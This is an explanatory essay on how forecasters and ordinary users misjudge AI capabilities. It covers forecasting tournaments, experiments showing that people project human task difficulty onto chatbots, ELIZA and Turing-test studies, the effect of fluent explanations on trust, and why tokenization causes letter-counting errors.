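| Carbon dioxide captured from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

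AI experts were less surprised by progress in AI than the superforecasters were, but on energy the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. This may be because experts tend to expect faster change in their own field than outsiders do. That would also help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

One possible reason for the difference is that a benchmark score can jump when one company releases a better model, while large-scale carbon capture requires people to build and pay for plants. Forecasting questions about benchmarks also usually count the best result by anybody, so each laboratory's attempt is another chance for the score to rise. But forecasters don't underestimate progress on every benchmark. In Steinhardt's contest, progress at recognising the altered pictures was slower than expected, and the AI Digest forecasters overestimated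 progress on SWE-bench Verified.

Revenue doesn't fit this explanation, because it depends on very many customers. The AI Digest forecasters, who expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on an old number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If the forecasters had applied the same 3.4-fold growth to that figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion, which is still far too low.

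These forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The best-supported finding is that forecasters repeatedly underestimated language models in mathematics and on exam questions between 2021 and 2025, at least until a group that followed the field closely came within a point of the actual result on FrontierMath. They did not underestimate everything about AI, and "benchmarks fast, real world slow" doesn't describe their mistakes well either.

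### Revising forecasts in both directions

Rapid progress has not moved every forecast date earlier. Metaculus has a long-running question on when a "weakly general" AI will appear, meaning a single system that can pass several set tests, including Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The median forecast moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, although AI improved on many benchmarks during that time.

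A forecast date can move later even if forecasters haven't lost confidence. Suppose someone thinks the chance of success is the same every month and gives even odds of success within three years. After eleven months without success, she will still give even odds for the next three years, so her median date will be eleven months later. The Metaculus date also depends on whether anyone runs all the required tests on a single system.

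The Forecasting Research Institute avoided part of this problem by asking the same people about a fixed year. In mid-2025, and again nine months later, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than a point, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point, so individuals disagreed about the direction much more than the averages suggest.

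Scored forecasts have so far given little guidance about whose long-range views deserve more trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of how well different kinds of forecaster do. This would help with short-range questions.

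People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still expect very different futures if they disagree about what those scores show. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expected general AI around 2031, and Erdil, who argued that it was decades away. Much of their disagreement was about how well benchmarks measure progress towards it. The 2022 tournament included a more direct question, which its organisers will settle in 2030 by checking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

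## Experiments on how people generalise from one success or failure

A benchmark score should change a forecast only if success on the benchmark is evidence about other tasks. People make the same kind of inference when they see a chatbot get one answer right or wrong and then decide whether to trust it with something else. Experimenters can study this inference closely because they can choose which answer a person sees and measure how much that person's expectations change.

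### The ability model

Teachers often judge pupils as if each had a single level of ability in a subject. Abler pupils are more likely to answer any given question correctly, and all pupils do worse on harder questions. Many standardised exams rely on a formula of this kind:

$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $\theta$ is the pupil's ability, $\delta$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for time horizons. In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call the general idea the *ability model*. They propose that people also apply it to machines, using human difficulty for $\delta$, which makes the idea of human projection precise enough to test.

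Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent passes 70% and 10%. The observer then sees the agent fail an easy task. By Bayes' rule, the belief that it is strong becomes

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.30} \approx 14\%$$

The same calculation for each possible result gives:

| Result | Belief that the agent is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
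|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 35% |
| Fails an easy task | 14% | 17% |
| Fails a hard task | 31% | 25% |
| Passes an easy task | 58% | 39% |
| Passes a hard task | 86% | 53% |

An easy failure and a hard success move the observer most. Strong agents rarely fail easy tasks and weak agents rarely pass hard ones, whereas both kinds usually pass easy tasks. (In the formal statement of Dreyfuss and Raux's model, the inequality for failures points the wrong way, apparently by mistake, since it would make hard failures the more damaging ones.)

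These updates are correct if the agent is a person, or a machine that finds the same tasks hard. Suppose instead that how hard people find a task has no effect on whether the machine passes it. A strong version passes 80% of all tasks, and a weak version passes 40%. Any failure should then lower an observer's belief that the machine is the strong version to 25%, and any success should raise it to 67%, whether people find the task easy or hard. An observer who sees this machine fail an easy task and reasons from the human figures will expect it to pass only 17% of hard tasks. The right figure is 50%, so she may give up on a machine that could do half of her hard tasks.

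### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

To test whether people reason like this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave every problem once to ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the adults, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly all adults solved.

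That December, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers and another 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. Each participant solved ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the person had solved each one, and was paid a small amount for accuracy. When the share of adults who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, estimates were about 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. These estimates were too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

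The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto it, or that they thought of it as a very able mathematician who would do well on most problems. Dreyfuss and Raux compared the ChatGPT group with the most optimistic tenth of the group judging human test-takers. These optimists' estimates fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT. So participants may have treated ChatGPT much as they would a person who was good at mathematics.

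Dreyfuss and Raux describe ChatGPT's results as uncorrelated with human difficulty. They report a slope of −0.001, with each answer scored as 0 or 1. On the scale used for beliefs, this is a fall of about one point for every 10 points of difficulty, with a margin of error that includes zero. Participants thus relied on human difficulty much more than the results justified, but the data can't rule out that it was slightly useful for predicting ChatGPT's results.

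In the second part of the experiment, participants estimated the chance that the agent would solve one hard problem. They then saw its result on a different problem and estimated again. The fitted slopes imply that ChatGPT's success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than its success on an easy one. Its failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than its failure on a hard one. Participants who predicted human answers showed the same pattern.

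The effect for successes is larger than the effect for failures, but it is weaker evidence for the ability model. The problem to be predicted was always hard, so people may have generalised more from a success on another hard problem simply because the two problems were more similar. Similarity can't explain the results for failures, because people generalised more from a failure on an easy problem, which was less similar to the one they were predicting.

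### Learning from sixty results

Dreyfuss and Raux explain why people may not correct a wrong first impression of AI even after seeing many results. A firm that fully projects human difficulty onto AI might try it only on a hard task. If AI does better than the firm's workers, the firm concludes that AI has more ability, must therefore be better at the easy task too, and should do both. If AI does worse, the firm concludes that it is worse at everything and stops using it. The firm never settles on using AI for just one task, even when that would be most profitable. A firm that refuses AI from the start sees no results, so it never discovers a mistake.

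They tested this with the same mathematics problems, divided into two colours. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned each of 60 problems to either the AI or a random person, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who would do ten more problems of each colour. The best decision was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

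The researchers introduced the AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. For the other participants, they called it a "black box" and removed every human reference, which they expected to weaken projection.

| Final decision | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| People for blue, AI for green | 55% | 73% |

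The first row amounts to about 20 people against 9. In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer also chose the AI for everything under the "black box" description, but the number who made the best decision was no higher. Dreyfuss and Raux think decisions didn't improve because many participants had misjudged which colour of problem people found harder, so they told the second sample that blue problems were at grade-school level and green ones at high-school level.

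The mistake also made little difference to the expected score. The best decision gives an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, and choosing the AI for everything gives 13.2. Some people may have made the mistake through bad luck. A participant who gave 15 of the 30 blue problems to the AI and 15 to people, then picked whichever had solved more, would wrongly pick the AI about 23% of the time, even without projection. Such bad luck should affect both groups about equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it could account for many of the individual mistakes. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that a humanlike presentation encourages people to hand over everything than it does about how common projection is.

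### The human generalization function

Those participants saw only mathematics, so the results don't show how far people generalise from a success in one subject to another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) addresses this question by studying the *human generalization function*, the rule for how a person's belief about a system's answer to one question changes after they see its answer to another.

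The researchers took questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were chosen to be difficult for language models. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

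In a pilot with randomly paired questions, people mostly didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed participants more of those. Their data are a good record of when people generalise, but not of how often they do so in everyday use.

People's reactions were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly distinguished them 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first answer was correct. According to BERT's predictions, people revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, seeing a model correctly answer a simple question about colour hardly affects what they expect of it in chemistry, but seeing it get that question wrong makes them more likely to revise.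 The worked example shows the same asymmetry, with success on an easy question raising the belief in "strong" by only 8 points and failure lowering it by 36.

A correct answer about a television sitcom, however, has little effect on what people expect in arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics but separate from ability in literature. If so, people use something like the ability model within a group of related subjects, rather than crediting a machine with one general intelligence.

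### Why a stronger model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues point out that if people choose which questions to give a model, its performance depends on their choices as well as on its answers. For example, suppose model A can do arithmetic but no calculus, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. B can answer everything that A can, but a user who sees it succeed at multivariable calculus will naturally trust it with single-variable calculus too.

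Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. The user of A asks only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The user of B asks all 300 and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as $c$ right answers do good, the net value is 100 for A and $200 - 100c$ for B. B is therefore better when $c$ is below 1, and A is better when $c$ is above 1.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They used BERT to simulate people's expectations and scored how well these matched each model's answers. They also varied the confidence threshold a person must reach before using the model. Someone who requires 99% confidence is treating a wrong answer as 99 times as important as a right one. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored best of the eight (0.569). At 99%, it scored worst (0.379), and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best (0.392).

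That reversal is weak evidence. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about questions the model got wrong. This confidence averaged roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. A gap of a point or two may be chance, since it comes from 500 sampled pairs and simulated beliefs. The score is also an average, so making fewer mistakes does not in itself improve it. People found GPT-4's mistakes about as hard to foresee as Alpaca's, but they would have met fewer of GPT-4's. The argument about models A and B is sound, but it is still unclear how often real models behave like B.

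### What people assume before seeing any results

The worked example began at 50%, but people don't usually start out neutral about a machine. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 online workers in January 2023 to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. The researchers had chosen language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the people, so correct estimates for the two would have been similar.

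Workers who received no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points more than they did, and another person to score only 0.8 points more. Workers who saw the true scores after every set made most of their corrections within the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, those with a high-scoring partner still rated an AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues used item response theory to analyse the workers' expectations of their partners, and found that the workers also expected an AI's performance to vary less between types of problem than a person's. People therefore seem to imagine a machine as abler and more consistent than an average person, which poorly describes a system that might be excellent at one topic and weak at another.

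### When people see ten results instead of one

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple to complex. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

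As expected, participants bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers had also expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids clearly more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference within the margin of error.

At first sight this conflicts with Dreyfuss and Raux's results, but the ability model itself explains why it might not. When an observer has seen an agent's results on a whole set of tasks, the exam formula gives

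$$P(\text{results} \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta r} \times e^{-D}}{\prod_i \left(1 + e^{\theta - \delta_i}\right)}$$

where $r$ is the number of tasks passed and $D$ is their total difficulty. Which tasks the agent passed affects only $D$, and the factor containing $D$ is the same for every level of ability, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Only the number of passes matters.

The worked example with strong and weak agents leads to much the same conclusion. Both kinds of agent have a 0.03 chance of failing an easy task and passing a hard one, so an observer who sees this stays at 50% belief in "strong". If the agent instead passes the easy task and fails the hard one, that belief falls to 38%, so the stranger pattern is slightly better evidence of strength. Participants who projected human difficulty perfectly would have had no reason to bid less after easy errors, so the result doesn't count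 against projection.

The result also does not rule out a modest effect, because the uncertainty leaves room for a difference of about 3 cents, as large as the difference that two extra errors made. Bids were also a crude measure. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and cared only about average winnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may have made them cautious.

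However, participants had a lower general opinion of how much AI helps them after easy errors than after hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a machine with unfamiliar weaknesses if its pattern of errors is easy to notice, as it was here. Their example is the calculator, which people rely on without hesitation although it is excellent at arithmetic and useless at language.

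### Misjudging AI at work

Mistakes in these experiments cost participants a few cents, but Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied professional work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), named for the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do, they gave management consultants access to GPT-4. According to the summary in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), access could worsen the consultants' performance on tasks beyond that boundary. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to consultants misjudging which tasks GPT-4 could do well.

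Projection would explain such misjudgements, since a consultant may find two tasks equally hard when GPT-4 can do only one of them. But an experiment that measures only the quality of work can't show whether projection was the cause. A consultant may have wrongly expected GPT-4 to succeed, or may have had no clear expectation and missed a mistake that looked plausible.

Expected time savings are easier to check. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), researchers ran three studies with 2,691 participants, using 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take and others did them, alone or with a chatbot:

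| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but expected far too much from the chatbot. On the easier versions of the tasks, using the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than working alone. Writing the request took an average of 49 seconds and reading the reply took 38.

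Trying the chatbot didn't correct the mistake. In another of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had used AI chose it again 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were more inclined to believe it saved time. An overlapping team found the same illusion among 1,237 people in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), but the tasks were nearly identical, so this is not an independent confirmation. In that study, tasks felt less demanding with AI even when they took just as long, which may explain the illusion.

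This error differs from projection, because participants were not treating the chatbot as human. They expected help from another person to save much less time. They may have been right that the chatbot would answer almost at once, and in the smaller study its replies took about three seconds on average. But they seem to have overlooked their own part of the work. On one logic problem, people expected the chatbot to save them more than two minutes, but using it made them nearly two minutes slower because its answers were long and hard to follow.

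Experienced workers can make a similar mistake on longer tasks. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 METR trial in which software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the developers still believed they had saved time.

Qi and Wang built a mathematical model of what happens when people overrate AI. In the model, workers divide limited time between projects and spend less on each one as their trust in the AI grows. As an invented example, a worker with an hour might check ten AI-written reports for six minutes each and end up with eight good ones. With a better AI, the same checking would give nine. But if she trusts the better AI so much that she checks thirty reports for two minutes each, and only a quarter turn out well, she ends up with seven or eight, a slightly worse result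 than with the weaker AI. The model shows that this can happen, but only data from real workplaces could show how often it does.

### Whether people still project, and whether they are wrong to

Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's prediction experiment judged ChatGPT 3.5 about a year after ChatGPT's release. People who have since spent years using better models may have learned that what is hard for humans is an unreliable guide to what is hard for models. Anthis and colleagues' study is more recent, but it measured bids after ten results, not beliefs after one. Even specialists may still project human patterns of ability onto models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers against assuming that skills that go together in people also go together in models. A model that can define a metaphor may be bad at recognising one.

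It is a separate question whether people who project are making a mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error, and their theory explains why. In it, a person estimates how hard a task is for a machine by combining human difficulty with a rough impression of the machine itself. The best weight to put on human difficulty is

$$\lambda = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + h^2}$$

where $s$ is the typical error in the person's impression, and $h$ is how far machine difficulty typically departs from human difficulty. If the impression is usually off by 20 points and the two difficulties differ by only 10, the right weight is 0.8. If they differ by 40 points, it is 0.2. A newcomer with hardly any impression of the machine should therefore project a great deal. She goes wrong only if she thinks the two kinds of difficulty are closer than they are.

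She could avoid projection by judging each kind of task only on the machine's record at it. How hard people find a task would then never mislead her, but she would have to test the machine on every kind of task before using it for that kind, and repeat the tests whenever a new model came out.

Whether projection misleads people also depends on the tasks. It would have worked fairly well on METR's software tasks, where models failed more often on tasks that took humans longer, and less well on the office tasks studied by Mertens and colleagues, where that link was weak. Its accuracy on the same tasks can also change as models improve. Recent models would probably solve nearly all of the 414 school problems. Someone who still gave them a 65% chance on the hardest ones would underestimate them by more than 30 points, about twice the error that people made in 2023. But someone who projected human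 difficulty while thinking of the model as a brilliant mathematician would expect it to solve every problem, and would be right. To distinguish these ways of reasoning today, researchers would need problems that the newest models still sometimes fail.

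## Experiments on how fluent language changes what people expect

In most of those experiments, participants saw whether each answer was right. People who ask a chatbot about something they can't check don't get that feedback, so they may judge the machine by how well it writes.

### ELIZA

The best-known early case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. People typed sentences on a typewriter connected to a computer, and the program typed replies. In its most famous version it imitated a therapist who says little and encourages the patient to keep talking. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how it produced a reply:

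1. The program looked up each word of the sentence in a list of keywords and picked the one with the highest rank. "Everybody" outranked "I", because someone who complains about everybody usually has a particular person in mind.
2. It tried the patterns attached to that keyword until one fitted. "It seems that you hate me" fits a pattern with "you" somewhere in the sentence and "me" at the end.
3. It put the words between "you" and "me" into a stock reply, "What makes you think I hate you".
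4. If it found no keyword, it typed an all-purpose remark such as "Please go on", or returned to something the person had said earlier.

ELIZA's patterns worked whatever the other words meant, and the largest list had only about 50 keywords. Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that the person talking to ELIZA likewise supplied any knowledge or insight behind its replies.

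Hofstadter described the *ELIZA effect* in the 1990s as people's tendency to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that computers string together.

The original evidence for the ELIZA effect was very thin. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he didn't say how many people he had tried it on or what he had told them. His most famous example was his secretary, and Berry and Ciston (2024), who study ELIZA's history, reproduce two versions of the story. In 1967 Weizenbaum wrote that she had watched him work on the program, asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was using the story to show how deeply people became involved with the program, and wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". But she knew she was typing to a machine, and she may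 just not have wanted her boss to read what she typed.

The sample ELIZA conversation that Weizenbaum published is not a reliable record. Berry and Ciston found a version from March 1965 in which some of the woman's lines are different, and they think he probably drew on several conversations.

Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a tool for studying how people interpret and misinterpret machines, not as a chatbot. He outlined experiments on this but, as far as anyone knows, never ran them. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA with experimental subjects in the 1960s. Team ELIZA's *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* describes surviving printouts from that work as the only known conversations between real people and the original program.

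### From fluent speech to understanding

People who credit a fluent machine with understanding are relying on an inference that works well for other people. Suppose that 90% of people who understand a subject can talk about it fluently, and that only 10% of those who don't understand it can. An observer who begins with even odds and then hears a fluent explanation should believe that the speaker understands with probability

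$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1} = 90\%$$

If every language model writes fluently, whether or not it can do the task, both figures become 100% and the observer should stay at 50%.

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) explains why fluent language can mislead people. It distinguishes *formal* language ability, which is command of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional* language ability, which is using language to get things done in the world. Functional ability also requires reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people mean. Even in people, reasoning can survive the loss of language. Some patients with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic or play chess.

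In a 2022 article, Mahowald and Ivanova asked GPT-3 to complete a sentence claiming that peanut butter and feathers taste great together. It generated the explanation that both have a nutty flavour. The grammar was perfect, but a person who wrote this would presumably be joking.

Mahowald and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were close to people in formal ability but uneven in functional ability. They warned against assuming that a system that is good at language must be good at thinking, or that one that reasons badly can't have learned much about language. Mahowald and Ivanova noted in 2022 that listeners often make a related mistake when they take people with a foreign accent to be less intelligent. Similarly, an oddly worded answer from a model may reveal little about whether it can do algebra.

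Later models have weakened the practical side of this argument. Fluent systems have solved open problems in mathematics, so a reader who applied the rule "fluent, but can't reason" would have badly underestimated them. The distinction has held up better. Mahowald and colleagues observed that models often needed special training or added components to do well at functional tasks. Developers have since made much of their progress in these ways, by training models on problems with answers a computer can check and by letting them run code.

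Fluency is also a less useful clue to a model's ability than it was in 2020, when a model that wrote three coherent paragraphs was probably one of the best available. ChatGPT already wrote fluently in 2022. A user who compares how well two current models write will learn little about which is better at mathematics.

### Telling machines from people

People also have unreliable ideas about what machine writing looks like. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman ran six experiments in which 4,600 participants read self-introductions like those on job, home-rental and dating sites and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. In the main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

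Participants tended to attribute a text to a person if it used "I" or contractions, or talked about family. Models trained on human writing do all of these too. When the researchers used these cues to produce machine-written introductions meant to seem human, participants judged them human more often than introductions written by people.

Conversation gives people more evidence to judge by, because they can ask questions. Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and then decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen ran this test with four systems in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant talked to a person and a system at the same time for five minutes.

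| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with instructions to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Judges who can't tell the difference should mistake the machine for the human half the time. ELIZA's 23% is what we would see if 46% of the judges guessed at random and the rest always spotted the machine. Guessing can't produce GPT-4.5's 73%, so many judges must have seen a difference between GPT-4.5 and the real person and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, as Jakesch's readers did with contractions.

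Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Judges identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 27% of the time, so it easily met his standard, about 25 years later than he predicted.

The Turing test is a poor measure of most other abilities. Judges took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, though only GPT-4o can translate, write programs and answer exam questions. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA scored 22% and the best version of GPT-3.5 scored 20%. The same GPT-4 model scored anywhere from 6% to 50%, depending on the instructions the researchers had given it.

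*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simpler version of the test, in which each participant talked to only one partner. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. Their strategies and reasons suggest that they relied more on style and social or emotional cues than on signs of intelligence in the traditional sense. A machine's success at casual chat is therefore very weak evidence about whether it will soon be able to keep a company's accounts.

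In these tests, somewhat under a quarter of judges took ELIZA for a person after five minutes. Weizenbaum never gave a figure for his own users, and this one doesn't show how many of them made the same mistake, because the judges had been told to look for a machine and some may not have been paying much attention.

### Long explanations and descriptions of a mind

People may be swayed by how an answer is written even when they know it came from a machine. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues had participants read language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the explanations the models normally give. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when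 the answers were no more accurate.

The length of an explanation is often a reasonable clue to whether a person knows a subject, since someone who doesn't soon runs out of things to say. It is a worse clue with a language model, which can write a long explanation of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one. Steyvers and colleagues partly remedied this by rewording the explanations to reflect how much probability the model gave to its answer, so that a doubtful answer came with an expression of doubt. Participants' estimates then became more accurate, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better.

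Hearing about a model before using it can also change what people expect of it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, to what extent such models have each of 40 mental capacities.

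| Type of capacity | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning or remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that included intentions and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point. Its script mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers excluded those five, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

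Viewers who attributed more mental capacities to the models did not trust them more. The companion group rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 in the group that watched the video about tools. Nine months later, in a study of 604 new participants, Chen and colleagues showed the videos again and asked eight difficult factual questions, which participants answered with help from an invented system, Theta. The companion video again raised belief in the models' mental capacities. But participants gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

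Whether Theta contradicted itself mattered far more. Participants agreed with it 85% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62% when it was not. Among those who had watched the video about machines, agreement after an inconsistent explanation fell to 57%. Whether Theta was right made no clear difference, because the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer themselves. Readers can be alert to contradictions, but a consistent explanation gives them no sign that an unfamiliar answer is wrong.

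Using Theta also seems to have reduced the video's effect. Companion viewers rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 if they did so before the questions and 5.41 if they did so afterwards. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, so lower ratings were sensible if participants noticed the mistakes.

### Mistakes that no person would make

A bizarre reply can lower people's expectations as quickly as polished prose may raise them. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting advice website ParentData. Dewey finds the stored question closest to the one a parent asks and shows its answer. People have checked all the stored answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives a sound answer to the wrong question.

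Some failures look much stranger than others. When a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, one reply explained where in the car to install it, and another discussed the best brand of baby food. Neither reply helps, but a distracted person might give the first. Dreyfuss and Raux collected five pairs of real exchanges like this. Other parents had rated the two replies in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to make one mistake than the other.

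The researchers then recruited 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or hoped to have one. Everyone saw the same three useful replies from Dewey, followed by two useless ones. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the more reasonable or the less reasonable useless reply from each pair. At the end, participants chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles.

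| | More reasonable mistakes | Less reasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the link to Dewey | 49% | 39% |
| Used Dewey within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Estimates of Dewey's accuracy also fell 80% more after the less reasonable mistakes than after the more reasonable ones. The result about later use is much less certain than the one about which link people chose, because it comes from about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other.

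Dreyfuss and Raux explain this as human projection, applied to similarity instead of difficulty. When two questions look unrelated to parents, they assume Dewey also treats the questions as unrelated, so they take the baby-food reply as a sign of gross incompetence. But Dewey matches questions by a mathematical measure of similarity that only partly agrees with human judgement, and parents rated most of its answers as very useful.

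That shows that parents who gave up on Dewey may have lost a good source of advice, but their inference may still have had some basis. A matching system that confuses car seats with baby food might make more mistakes than one that stays on topic. Testing this would have required comparing several systems to see whether those with stranger errors also made more errors.

Some absurd mistakes have a simple explanation. In 2024 many people shared examples of leading chatbots insisting that the word "strawberry" contains two r's. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT failed this question although it had passed an MBA course. The mistake follows from the way language models take in text:

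1. Before the text reaches the model, software cuts it into chunks called tokens, which are often longer than one letter. It might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry".
2. The software replaces each chunk with a number from a fixed list. The model receives three numbers and no letters.
3. To count the r's, the model must have learned from other text how each chunk is spelled. It then has to add one r from "str", none from "aw" and two from "berry".

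The model is rather like someone who has often heard a word but seldom seen it written. A person who miscounts the letters in a word in front of them is careless or can barely read, and we would be right to doubt their other work. A model's miscount, though, is mainly evidence about tasks that depend on individual letters. Someone who knew about tokens could have predicted that the model would also have trouble with anagrams, but would have had no reason to expect trouble with translation.

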